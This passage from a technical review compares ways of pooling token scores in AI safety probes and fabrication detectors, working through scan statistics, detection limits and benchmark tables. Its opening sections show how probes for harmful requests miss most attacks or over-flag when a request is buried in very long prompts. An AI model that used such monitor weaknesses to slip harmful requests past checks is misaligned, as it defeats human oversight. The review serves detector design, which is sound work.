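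The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long. For each type of probe, they trained from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest error on a validation set, which also contained no long prompts. They used the same set to choose the threshold, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They then built long test prompts by combining a request with whole code repositories. The benign prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

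| Pooling rule | Benign long prompts flagged | Harmful long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention-trained probe with a maximum instead | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of an exponential moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Maximum of 10-token rolling means | 1.2% | 3.0% |

A head is a separately learned way of scoring tokens, and the probe adds up its heads' results. The rolling-means probe also uses attention weights inside each window, so it differs slightly from the plain version defined above. The moving average gives half its weight to the newest token and is about as smooth as a three-token average, which may be why its false-positive rate falls between those of the rolling means and the pure maxima.

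The calculations predict both failures. The mean dilutes the request to almost nothing. Attention weighting delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. For a 100-token request to hold half the total weight among 900,000 other tokens, each of its tokens needs about 9,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. Taking maxima removes the dilution but introduces length inflation, and each head contributes its own inflated maximum. A maximum probe with fewer heads flagged 7.8% of the benign prompts instead of 82.1%, although results for this type of probe varied widely between starting points.

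These error rates depend on the thresholds as well as the pooling rules. A threshold set on long prompts would probably restore much of the maximum's performance, since harmful requests may still score above the inflated benign level. It would help the mean less, because most of the mean's signal is gone. Training on long prompts is another option. An attention probe trained that way flagged 1.2% of benign prompts and missed 1.3% of harmful ones, but training took 22 times the resources.

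The rolling-means probe did almost as well without any long training data, which is the strongest evidence so far for pooling over short windows. But the test was fairly small and covered only one domain. The miss rates in the table are consistent with a set of 231 harmful prompts, in which 3.0% would be seven misses. A request for an attack is also probably a longer and stronger signal than a wrong date, so these figures are weak evidence of how many fabrications the same rule would catch.

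### Maximum pooling for fabrication

For fabrication itself, the best direct comparison is by Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*. Their maximum is not the maximum over token scores defined above. A small network first turns each token's activations into 256 features. The detector then takes the highest value of each feature over all tokens, and a linear formula combines these 256 maxima into one score. If $u_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ at token $i$ and $w_j$ is its weight, the two rules are

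$$\underbrace{\sum_j w_j \max_i u_{ij}}_{\text{feature-wise maximum}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\max_i \sum_j w_j u_{ij}}_{\text{maximum over token scores}} .$$

Suppose two features each have weight 1, and one token has the values 2 and 0 while another has 0 and 2. The feature-wise maximum takes each feature's highest value across the tokens and adds them, giving 4. Scoring each token first and then taking the maximum gives 2. The feature-wise rule can combine different clues from different places, but its score doesn't belong to any one token, so it can support a verdict on the whole answer without showing where the error is.

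Fujikawa and Sato compared this rule with averaging the same kind of features, using three models and four sets of short questions. Average answer length ranged from 6 to 35 tokens. The maximum had the higher AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and question set, by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points when averaged over the four question sets. This advantage depended on the learned features. When they pooled the raw activations before applying the network, the maximum had a lower AUROC than the mean in nine of the twelve combinations.

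They also give a reason why averaging should hurt during training. If a feature is active on only $s$ of an answer's $T$ tokens, with activations of similar size, the gradient (the signal that adjusts the network) is at least $T/s$ times as large under the maximum as under the mean. For a feature active on 10 of 740 tokens, $T/s$ is 74.

The maximum's advantage over the mean shrank on long answers for one of the two models tested, although it should have grown. On LongFact++, where answers are about 740 tokens long, the maximum had an AUROC of 0.783 for Llama-3.1-8B and the mean had 0.759. For Llama-3.3-70B, both had 0.739, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.007 to 0.009.

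The labels may explain part of this. Fujikawa and Sato counted an answer as fabricated only if at least 10% of its checked entities were unsupported, and the median answer had 13 or 14 checked entities. An answer with one false entity out of 13 counted as clean, so a rule that flagged it for that entity was marked wrong. The mean does better under these labels because they partly measure how much of the answer is wrong. The test doesn't show which rule is better at finding one bad citation in an otherwise sound answer.

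In their tests, HaMI, an earlier detector that averages the highest 10% of token scores, did worse than the feature-averaging network in eleven of the twelve short-answer tests and on both sets of long answers, where it reached 0.711 and 0.665. The two detectors also differ in network and training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pooling rule. But it suggests that scoring each token in isolation loses information that no later pooling can recover.

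The scores also have to suit the rule that pools them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied probes fitted to the last token of a text to every token and kept the maximum score. This was worse than using the last token's score alone in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 in AUROC for truthfulness. A probe trained only on final tokens can give meaningless high scores to other tokens, and taking the maximum selects those scores. The span-maximum loss of Obeso and colleagues avoids this mismatch for entities because it trains the probe on the same maximum that later produces the entity's score.

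### Requiring several windows to agree

A single window can still raise a false alarm when harmless text resembles the target. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with probes for dangerous biological and chemical requests, which reacted to technical terms in legitimate scientific conversations. They average the several highest window means instead of keeping only the top one. During training they also penalise uneven window scores on harmless conversations, which discourages isolated spikes. At a false-positive rate of 1% per conversation, they report catching about a third more harmful conversations than strong earlier probes did.

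Agreement between overlapping windows is weaker evidence than it seems because they share tokens. With 16-token windows that advance one token at a time, a spike at a single token raises the scores of sixteen windows, so the highest few may all come from the same place. Windows that don't overlap would provide more independent evidence, but requiring several of them to agree would suit harmful intent that runs through a conversation better than an isolated fabrication. A fabricated ten-token citation can fit in one short window, with no sign of the error elsewhere in the answer.

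## Scan statistics: searching every window

The ten-token window detected the invented citation more than 90% of the time because its length happened to be right. A scan statistic tries windows of every length, so nobody has to choose the right one in advance.

### The highest standardized total

Let $x_i$ be the score of token $i$ after subtracting the mean of clean scores and dividing by their standard deviation. The standardized total of the window from token $j$ to token $k$, and the scan statistic, are

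$$T(j,k)=\frac{\sum_{i=j}^{k}x_i}{\sqrt{k-j+1}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad M=\max_{j\le k}T(j,k).$$

If clean scores are independent and follow a bell curve, every $T(j,k)$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean text, so totals from windows of different lengths are comparable. Walther (2021), in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*, derives the formula from the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is $T^2/2$. This ratio measures how much better a raised mean in the window explains the scores than no raised mean.

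Take twelve tokens with these scores:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 2.6 | −1.5 | −1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

The scores spike at token 4 and are moderately high at tokens 7 to 10. The scores in that run add up to 4.6, so its standardized total is $4.6/\sqrt4=2.3$. Token 4 alone has 2.6, and none of the other 77 windows has a higher total, so $M=2.6$. This is weak evidence, because on clean text at least one of twelve single tokens reaches 2.6 about 5% of the time, and the 66 longer windows add further chances.

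The 2,000-token answer has 2,001,000 windows. To flag 1% of clean answers, the threshold for $M$ must be about 4.9, compared with 4.3 when the search uses only ten-token windows. The window that exactly covers the citation has an expected total of 5.7 and exceeds 4.9 about 79% of the time. Not knowing the length therefore reduces power somewhat, but far less than using the mean or the maximum would.

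Skipping this correction can cause frequent errors. *Detecting Is Not Counting* (Chen, 2026) studies lower bounds on the number of watermarked tokens in a passage. When Chen picked the interval with the highest count in each human-written document and used a bound meant for one prespecified interval, the bound was too high in 56.4% or 70.8% of documents, depending on the model. The bound from Chen's CountScan, which covers all intervals at once, was too high in at most 0.2%. CountScan's correction adds the logarithm of the text's length to the evidence required. For one model, this reduced the number of tokens it could certify in a 128-token passage by 11.4 on average. A loss of that size would let it certify few or none of the tokens in a ten-token span.

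### Why short windows dominate, and the length penalty

A 2,000-token output contains 2,000 single tokens, but only 200 ten-token windows that don't overlap, and only 20 hundred-token ones. Overlapping windows share most of their tokens, so they add few independent chances. The largest of $m$ independent bell-curve values is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m}$. On clean text, the best window of length $w$ therefore scores roughly

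$$\sqrt{2\ln(n/w)},$$

or 3.9 for one token, 3.3 for ten and 2.4 for a hundred. Very short windows produce most of the high totals on clean text, and the threshold has to be high enough to exclude them. A hundred-token passage then has to reach the same threshold, although chance alone rarely produces such a total at its length.

The standard remedy subtracts this chance level from each window's total before taking the maximum. In the twelve-token example, it changes the winner:

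| Window | Standardized total | Length penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 4 | 2.60 | 2.23 | 0.37 |
| Tokens 7–9 | 2.02 | 1.67 | 0.36 |
| Tokens 7–10 | 2.30 | 1.48 | 0.82 |
| Tokens 4–10 | 1.74 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| All twelve | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |

In theory, as the text grows, a penalized scan becomes as good at every length as a scan given the right length in advance. In practice, the penalty can make an isolated high score harder to detect. Walther and Perry (2020), in *Calibrating the scan statistic*, used nearly the same penalty, with $en/w$ in place of $n/w$. In a sequence of 1,000 scores, a single score had to reach 4.14 under the plain scan but 5.09 under the penalized one. That increase is almost as large as the one from making the sequence a hundred times longer, which raises the plain threshold to 5.21.

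The penalized threshold falls as windows get longer, while the plain one stays at 4.14. By these figures, the two are equal at about 28 tokens, and the penalized threshold is higher for shorter windows. Roughly nine in ten of RAGTruth's fabricated spans have at most 20 tokens, so the simple penalty would make most of them harder to find.

Walther and Perry recommend a milder penalty:

$$\sqrt{2\ln\!\left[\frac{en}{w}(1+\ln w)^2\right]}.$$

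In a 2,000-token output it is 4.15 for one token, 4.17 for ten and 3.86 for a hundred, so it treats short windows almost alike and still gives long ones some advantage. In the twelve-token example, it makes token 4 the highest-scoring window again. For fabrications of typical length, the plain scan is close to the best of these choices. The penalties matter more for paragraph-length passages.

Both penalties assume normally distributed scores, but the blocked scan doesn't need to. It groups windows whose lengths are within a factor of two of each other and sets a separate threshold for each group by simulation. Measuring those thresholds on clean outputs instead would suit fabrication detectors, whose null distribution has no known formula.

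### A sparse grid of windows

The number of windows grows with the square of the text's length, and a 20,000-token output has about 200 million. Most are nearly redundant, because moving one end of a 500-token window by a single token changes its total very little.

Walther and Perry therefore let a window's ends fall only on a grid, which is coarser for longer windows. For lengths from $m$ up to $2m$, where $m$ is a power of two, the ends must be multiples of

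$$d=\left\lceil \frac{m}{\sqrt{2\ln(en/m)}}\right\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the 2,000-token answer, the spacing is 1 for windows under four tokens, 3 for those of 8 to 15 tokens, and 47 for those of 128 to 255. This leaves about 12,200 windows out of two million. In general the number grows no faster than about $n\log n$. The citation occupies tokens 1,204 to 1,213, and the best grid window covers the first nine of them, so the expected total drops only from 5.7 to 5.4.

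With so few windows, a simple correction for the number of tests is practical. Walther and Perry's Bonferroni scan divides the permitted false-positive rate among the groups of lengths, then equally among the windows in each group. In the example, a 1% rate gives thresholds of about 4.89 for windows under eight tokens and 4.75 for windows of 8 to 15. The scan needs no simulation, but it does require knowing the null distribution of each window's total far into its tail.

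Watermarks meet that condition. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta whose basic token scores have a sum that follows a known gamma distribution on unmarked text. The detector searches a sparse set of windows with geometrically increasing lengths. It can still detect marked passages with confidence when they make up about a tenth of the document, while tests on the whole text fail.

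Screening fixed blocks first takes even less computation. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) compares each block's total with the highest block total expected on unwatermarked text, then searches for a passage's exact ends only around the blocks that exceed it. This works well for long passages, but a block much longer than a fabricated citation would dilute the citation's signal.

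### Other ways to scan

The original scan statistic used one fixed window length, as the rolling-window probes do. A compromise between searching one length and searching every length is to search a limited range of lengths. In the running example, searching only windows of up to 20 tokens lowers the threshold from 4.9 to about 4.8. The gain is small because the search still includes the short windows, which cause most of the false alarms.

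The average likelihood ratio replaces the maximum with an average over all windows:

$$A=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j\le k}\exp\!\left(\frac{T(j,k)^2}{2}\right).$$

A raised passage adds to the sum through many overlapping windows, while an isolated spike adds to it mainly through one. In the twelve-token example, token 4 alone adds 29, but the six windows of two or more tokens inside the run together add about 40. Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, compared the methods on 10,000 simulated scores. The raised passage had an expected standardized total of 4, whatever its length. The table gives the power at a false-positive rate of 5% per sequence.

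| Length of raised passage | Plain scan | Average over all windows | Average over a sparse grid | Penalized scan | Blocked scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 28% | 36% | 37% | 41% |
| 500 | 41% | 58% | 61% | 61% | 59% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 91% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

Averaging is a large improvement for long passages but probably worse for short ones, since it already does worse at 100 tokens and the theory predicts a disadvantage for the smallest signals. It can also show only whether something is wrong, not where, because it doesn't single out a window.

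Some detectors produce only flags, or scores with such extreme spikes that counting flags is safer than adding scores. The count-based scan, which Martin Kulldorff developed in 1997, suits these cases. Suppose an output has $C$ flagged tokens, $c$ of them in a window of length $w$. If flags were spread evenly, the window would contain $E=Cw/n$. When $c>E$, the log-likelihood ratio is

$$c\ln\frac{c}{E}+(C-c)\ln\frac{C-c}{C-E}.$$

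At a flag threshold of 2.33, the running example has about 23 flags. Three are in the citation, where an even spread would put 0.115. The formula gives 7.1. Walther recommends taking $\sqrt{2\times 7.1}\approx 3.8$, which behaves approximately like a standardized total. The original scores gave 5.7, so reducing them to flags lowers the value by about a third and leaves the citation well below the scan's threshold.

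Kulldorff's approach also compares the inside of a window with the outside, which helps when a detector scores some subjects higher than others. *Efficient Regression Models for Scan Statistics* (2026) gives the version for a sequence of scores. This version fits one constant inside the window and another outside, then measures how much this reduces the squared error compared with a single constant for the whole sequence. The citation's expected total barely changes, from 5.69 to 5.68, because the other 1,990 tokens provide an accurate baseline. A fabrication that filled most of an answer would raise its own baseline and become harder to detect.

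Subset scanning drops the requirement that suspicious tokens be neighbours. There are $2^n$ possible subsets, but for many scoring rules the best one consists of the most suspicious items, so it is enough to sort them and try the top one, the top two and so on. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, use a rule based on p-values. If $N_\alpha$ of a subset's $N$ p-values are below $\alpha$, its score is

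$$\frac{|N_\alpha-N\alpha|}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}},$$

maximized over several values of $\alpha$. For a single run of bad tokens, ignoring position is very costly. Applied to the whole running example with $\alpha=0.01$, the formula compares about 22.9 small p-values with an expected 20, a difference of only 0.65 standard deviations. *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2011) estimates that when raised scores are consecutive, the smallest detectable shift falls by a factor of roughly the square root of their number, or about three for ten tokens.

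### The p-value from DNA search

Karlin and Altschul (1990), in *Methods for assessing the statistical significance of molecular sequence features*, handled unknown lengths differently. They wanted to know when a stretch of a protein or DNA sequence was too unusual to be chance, and the sequence-search program BLAST uses their theory. Their statistic $S$ is the highest total score of any segment, without dividing by the square root of its length. They required the average score on clean text to be negative, so each extra clean token lowers the total on average. $S$ is the highest value reached by a running total that resets to zero whenever it goes negative, so it can be found in one pass through the text.

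The further the average score lies below zero, the more the search favours short windows. Subtracting 0.5 from each of the twelve scores gives tokens 7 to 10 a total of 2.6 and token 4 a total of 2.1. Subtracting 0.9 instead reverses the order, with a total of 1.0 for tokens 7 to 10 and 1.7 for token 4.

For a clean text of $n$ tokens, the p-value is approximately

$$p=1-e^{-Kn e^{-\lambda S}},$$

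where $\lambda$ is the only positive solution of

$$\sum_v p_v e^{\lambda v}=1$$

and $p_v$ is the probability that a clean token has score $v$. The quantity $Kne^{-\lambda S}$ is the expected number of separate segments that reach $S$ by chance. $\lambda$ sets the value of a point. Each additional $0.69/\lambda$ points halves the expected number of chance segments. $K$ adjusts for the fact that neighbouring starting positions aren't separate chances.

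Suppose a detector flags 10% of clean tokens, and each flagged token scores +1 and any other −1. Then $0.1e^\lambda+0.9e^{-\lambda}=1$, so $e^\lambda=9$ and $\lambda\approx2.2$, and each extra point makes a segment nine times less likely to arise by chance. For these scores, $K$ is $(0.9-0.1)^2/0.9\approx0.71$. In a 2,000-token output, six flagged tokens in a row score 6, which has a p-value of 0.0027. Ten tokens with seven flags, about what the invented citation would produce, score 4, which has a p-value of 0.19.

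Scores work better when they use more information than flags. Karlin and Altschul show that the best score for a letter is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the segments sought to its frequency elsewhere. In the running example, this replaces each score $s$ with $1.8s-1.62$, which makes $\lambda$ exactly 1 and $K$ about 0.2. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate per answer is then 10.6. The citation's total has an expected value of 16.2 and crosses the threshold 84% of the time, slightly more often than with the scan. The advantage comes from knowing the size of the shift, which a real user would have to estimate.

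The formula can also combine several suspicious segments, because the number of chance segments follows a Poisson distribution. In a fruit-fly sodium channel protein, Karlin and Altschul found that the strongest positively charged segment had a p-value of 0.034. Three segments exceeded a lower threshold, and the probability of finding that many by chance was 0.005. Similarly, several mildly suspicious passages in a model's answer could together be stronger evidence of a problem than the most suspicious passage alone.

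These results depend on assumptions about clean text. At least one score must be positive, or there would be nothing to find. The mean score must be negative, because with a positive mean the best segment tends to be the whole text. With a mean of exactly zero, $S$ grows like $\sqrt n$ instead of $\ln n$, so the formula no longer applies. The text must also be fairly long. Karlin and Altschul consider 150 letters enough in practice, while NCBI's *The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores* describes the p-values as somewhat conservative for short sequences, because a high-scoring segment can't start right at the end.

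The hardest assumption for fabrication detectors to meet is that clean scores are independent draws from one known distribution. The theory extends to some forms of dependence, but $\lambda$ changes. With a correlation time of 22 tokens, as in Itkin's recurrent detector, $\lambda$ would fall to roughly 1/22 of its value, and the citation's total would be unremarkable. The assumption of a single distribution does not hold for proteins either. According to NCBI, up to a quarter of their amino acids lie in regions with a heavily skewed composition. These regions can score very highly for uninteresting reasons, so BLAST filters them out before searching. Lists of names or figures in a model's answer may well need similar treatment.

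### What exists for fabrication and deception

No published work appears to apply a full scan statistic, with windows of many lengths and a threshold set for the maximum score across them, to token-level fabrication or deception scores. Rateike and colleagues come closest in method, but they searched for groups of separate sentences and activation nodes instead of passages within an answer. Their test sets had 800 short statements such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya", 10% of them false. The search needed only true statements as a reference. On one layer of the model OPT, 45% of the statements it flagged were false, and it found 60.5% of the false ones. For a classifier trained on labelled falsehoods about other topics, those figures were 33% and 74.2%. On the older model BERT, the search did little better than random flagging, and sometimes worse.

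*Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) is closer in purpose. It scores an answer by its least confident span, using only the probabilities of the generated tokens. This score beat the single lowest token probability in seven of eight comparisons, by up to ten points, which supports pooling neighbouring tokens. But it is a ranking score, with no p-value that accounts for the search over spans.

Other methods use the order of tokens without searching windows. *CORTEX* (2026) smooths token scores with a model in which neighbouring labels tend to agree, and Itkin treats the start of a fabrication as a change-point. The detector in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* applies a threshold to each token and joins adjacent flagged tokens into spans. At a threshold of 2.33, it would typically flag only two or three fragments of the invented citation.

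Window searches are much more common in watermark detection. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025), for example, converts tokens to p-values and looks for the split where the distributions on the two sides differ most. It describes this statistic as closely related to the scan statistic. The same searches would run unchanged on fabrication scores, but their thresholds would have to be set using clean outputs with the same autocorrelation as the text under review.

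## How strong a short signal must be to be found

The full scan catches the invented citation about 79% of the time because the detector raises the score of each of the citation's ten tokens by 1.8. A weaker detector would do worse, and a simple model shows by how much. In this model, an output has $n$ independent, normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1. Their mean is 0, except in one segment of $L$ consecutive tokens, where it is $\mu$. The goal is to flag 80% of outputs with such a segment while flagging 5% of clean outputs.

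### The shift each rule needs

For the mean of all scores, the segment moves the output's standardized total by $\mu L/\sqrt n$. A clean total exceeds 1.645 in 5% of cases, and 80% power requires an expected total 0.84 above that threshold. So

$$\mu = \frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt n}{L} \approx \frac{2.49\sqrt n}{L}.$$

For the maximum, the threshold $t$ satisfies $\Phi(t)^n=0.95$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that one clean score stays below $t$. With $n=2000$, $t$ is 4.05. The rule misses the segment when every token stays below $t$, so 80% power means

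$$\Phi(t)^{\,n-L}\,\Phi(t-\mu)^{L}=0.2 .$$

For a window of the right length, let $c_L$ be the threshold that the highest standardized total of length $L$ exceeds in 5% of clean outputs. It is about 4.05 for one token, 3.92 for ten and 3.45 for a hundred. The window that covers the segment has an expected total of $\mu\sqrt L$, which gives

$$\mu=\frac{c_L+0.84}{\sqrt L}.$$

This ignores windows that only partly overlap the segment. Counting them lowers the requirement by up to a tenth. A scan over all lengths has a threshold of about 4.5 instead of $c_L$.

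| Length of segment | Mean | Maximum | Window of the right length | Scan over all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 111 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 10 tokens | 11 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 tokens | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

To find a ten-token segment, a window needs a shift of 1.5, which corresponds to a token-level AUROC of 0.86, and the maximum needs a shift of 3.0, which corresponds to 0.98. Good published detectors reach about 0.90, so under this model they are strong enough to find the segment with a window but not with the maximum. No realistic detector could find it with the mean.

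Output length affects detection with the window much less than detection with the mean. If the output grows from 200 to 20,000 tokens, the shift needed to detect a ten-token segment rises from 1.3 to 1.7 with the window and from 3.5 to 35 with the mean.

### The detection boundary

A cleverer test than the window can't do much better. Chan and Walther state the limit for segments that are short compared with the text. As the text grows, some test can find the segment almost every time if $\mu\sqrt L$ exceeds

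$$\sqrt{2\ln(n/L)}$$

by a margin that grows, however slowly. If $\mu\sqrt L$ is noticeably below this boundary, no test does better than flagging outputs at random. In a 2,000-token output, the boundary corresponds to a shift of 3.9 for one token, 1.0 for ten and 0.24 for a hundred.

The reason is easiest to see if the detector gets some help. Cut the output into $m=n/L$ separate blocks and reveal that the segment fills exactly one of them, chosen at random. Only the standardized totals $T_1,\dots,T_m$ of the blocks now matter. If $\delta=\mu\sqrt L$ is known too, the most powerful test possible compares the average likelihood ratio

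$$\Lambda=\frac1m\sum_{b=1}^m e^{\,\delta T_b-\delta^2/2}$$

with a threshold. Each term has mean 1 on clean text. The raised block has a total near $\delta$, so it typically adds $e^{\delta^2/2}/m$ to the average. That contribution reaches 1 only when $\delta=\sqrt{2\ln m}$, which is the boundary.

A 2,000-token output divides into $m = 200$ segments of ten tokens each. With a shift of 0.6 per token, the raised block typically adds 0.03 to an average that varies by much more than that on clean text. With a shift of 1.5, it typically adds nearly 400. In practice, the block boundaries and the size of the shift are unknown, so detection is at least as hard.

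*Near-Optimal Detection of Geometric Objects by Fast Multiscale Methods* (Arias-Castro, Donoho and Huo, 2005) uses this argument with blocks of two tokens, which gives a boundary of $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ that does not account for length. Longer blocks give the sharper version above.

Searching every window only slightly raises the signal strength needed for detection, because windows overlap and their totals are correlated. The highest total in a clean text grows like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, or 3.9 for 2,000 tokens, as if there were only about $n$ independent tests. A text has about $n^2/2$ windows, and if their totals were independent, the highest would be near $\sqrt{4\ln n}$, or 5.5. The correlation between the totals of two windows is the number of tokens they share, divided by the geometric mean of their lengths. Repeatedly halving the text produces only about $2n$ windows, yet every window contains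 one of these that is at least roughly a quarter as long, so the correlation between their totals is at least about 0.5. Joining a few of the halved pieces gives a much closer match.

### What the boundary leaves out

The boundary is sharp only for very long texts. At realistic lengths, the chance of detection rises gradually with the size of the shift. In a 2,000-token output, the ten-token window still finds its segment about a third of the time at a shift of 1.0. Finding it 80% of the time requires a shift about 45% larger.

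Walther and Perry show that the asymptotic theory reveals little about practice. They prove that a scan that eventually finds every sufficiently strong short segment still does so with 100 added to its threshold, although that test would be useless on any real text. They therefore simulated the smallest shift that each method finds with 80% power when it flags 10% of clean sequences. The table converts their results for 10,000 scores into the required standardized total, $\mu\sqrt L$.

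| Method | 1 token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical boundary | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Plain scan | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Scan with the simple length penalty | 6.1 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Scan with the milder penalty | 5.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Bonferroni scan | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

For a ten-token segment, the totals the methods require differ by less than 7%, but all are at least 40% above the boundary. This gap shrinks very slowly as the number of scores grows. With a million scores, the milder penalty still requires a total of 6.3, against a boundary of 4.8. For fabrications of typical length, a better detector therefore helps far more than a better scan.

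### When the bad tokens are scattered

Windows help only when the bad tokens are adjacent. Bad tokens are sometimes scattered, as when an answer contains several fabricated names and entropy rises only at the first token of each. Higher criticism is a test for scattered bad tokens. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce an average of 12.5.

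Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, make the same comparison at every significance level instead of only one. Convert each token's score to a p-value and sort them so that $p_{(1)}$ is the smallest. The statistic is

$$HC=\max_{i\le\alpha_0 n}\;\frac{\sqrt n\,\big(i/n-p_{(i)}\big)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}},$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the largest significance level considered, such as one half. At each level, the formula measures how many standard deviations the count of small p-values lies above its expected value. Rateike and colleagues' search over subsets uses nearly the same quantity.

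Suppose $k$ of the $n$ tokens are bad, in random places, and $k$ is smaller than $\sqrt n$. The highest clean score is near $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, and the luckiest bad token scores about $\mu+\sqrt{2\ln k}$. The maximum therefore works when

$$\mu>\sqrt{2\ln n}-\sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

The boundary for all tests comes from earlier work by the statistician Yuri Ingster. When $k$ is below $n^{1/4}$, it is the same as the maximum's. Between $n^{1/4}$ and $n^{1/2}$, it is lower,

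$$\mu>\sqrt{2\ln(\sqrt n/k)},$$

and Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism reaches it without knowing $k$ or $\mu$. When the shift is small, the strongest evidence lies near $2\mu$ instead of near $\mu$. Few bad tokens score that high, but even fewer clean ones do. The maximum misses this evidence because it looks only at the single highest score.

In an output of 2,000 tokens, higher criticism has an advantage when about 7 to 45 tokens are bad. With ten bad tokens, the two detection boundaries are almost equal, at shifts of 1.73 for higher criticism and 1.75 for the maximum. With forty, they are 0.47 and 1.18, but the practical gain is much smaller than this difference. At a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, detecting forty scattered bad tokens requires a shift of 2.8 with the mean, 2.3 with the maximum and, by a rough calculation, a little over 2 with higher criticism.

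Donoho and Jin's figures show the same problem. In one case that is detectable in theory, the number of bad scores is the square root of the total. Even with ten billion scores, the expected signal was 2.29 standard deviations, while the maximum over all levels reaches about 2.50 on clean data.

Higher criticism also has a weakness on clean text, where the smallest p-value alone pushes the statistic above 10 about 1% of the time. To address this, Donoho and Jin ignore p-values below $1/n$, and they found that this helps in samples of moderate size.

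The choice between higher criticism and a scan depends mostly on how the bad tokens are arranged. To detect ten adjacent tokens, the scan needs a shift of 1.7, while higher criticism needs about 3 because it ignores position. If the ten are scattered, the scan relies mainly on single tokens and needs a shift of about 3.4. Entropy shifts by only about 1.2 at the first fabricated token, so neither method would reliably use it to detect ten separate fabrications in a 2,000-token answer.

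Higher criticism doesn't require scores that follow a bell curve. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), it reaches the boundary in many other settings, including when the bad scores are more spread out than the clean ones. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) notes that this extra spread changes the boundary. The method still needs accurate p-values, which require knowing or estimating the distribution of clean scores.

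### How the model's assumptions change the table

Real scores violate the model in several ways. The next table shows the ten-token row recalculated for these cases, with $n=2000$ and the same 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. Where the shift varies across tokens, the table gives the shift required at the first token.

| Change to the model | Mean | Maximum | Window of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
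| None | 11 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Neighbouring scores have correlation 0.5 | 19 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Neighbouring scores have correlation 0.94 | over 50 | about 4 | about 4 |
| Later tokens rise 45% as much as the first | 22 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Only the first token rises | 111 | 4.9 | 15 |
| Three such spans | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Ten such spans | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

In the rows with correlated scores, the correlation falls geometrically with distance. A correlation of 0.5 raises the shift the window needs by more than half. At 0.94, the figure for Itkin's recurrent detector, the window loses its advantage over the maximum. That detector's AUROC of 0.840 corresponds to a shift of only 1.4. If it raised the scores of ten tokens by that amount each, a ten-token window would flag the faulty answer barely more often than a clean one.

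This result depends on how the scores are combined. At a correlation of 0.94, the difference between two neighbouring clean scores has a standard deviation of 0.35. A sudden jump of 1.4 would stand out, so a test for jumps at the edges of a segment could do much better than a sum. But a detector that smooths the noise probably smooths the edges too, as Itkin's does.

The window also does worse when the signal is uneven. Walther and Perry show that their guarantee still holds if $\mu$ is the average shift across the segment, but a high first token followed by ordinary ones raises that average only a little. The row with a 45% rise matches the probe in *External Observers May See More Clearly*. The probe's first-token shift is 1.8, but the window needs 3.0. Even with independent scores, the window would flag only about a quarter of 2,000-token answers that contain one ten-token span.

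Weighting the tokens to match the signal's shape, when that shape is known, barely helps this probe. It helps much more when almost all the signal is at the start. A weighted window then behaves like the maximum and needs a shift of about 4.9 instead of 15. An unknown shape is harder to exploit. *Rate-Optimal Detection of Very Short Signal Segments* (2014), motivated by the search for altered stretches of DNA, treats known, smooth and arbitrary shapes as separate problems.

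It is easier to detect that an answer contains an error when it has several bad spans. With three spans, the window has three chances to detect one, and the required shift falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The mean improves most because it adds up all the evidence, and with ten spans it is almost as good as the window. Applying higher criticism to blocks instead of tokens might combine the strengths of both. A 2,000-token answer has 200 ten-token blocks, and ten bad ones would fall within the range where higher criticism has an advantage. But the power to detect any particular span doesn't improve, so finding all of them is as hard as before.

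### Measured power on short texts

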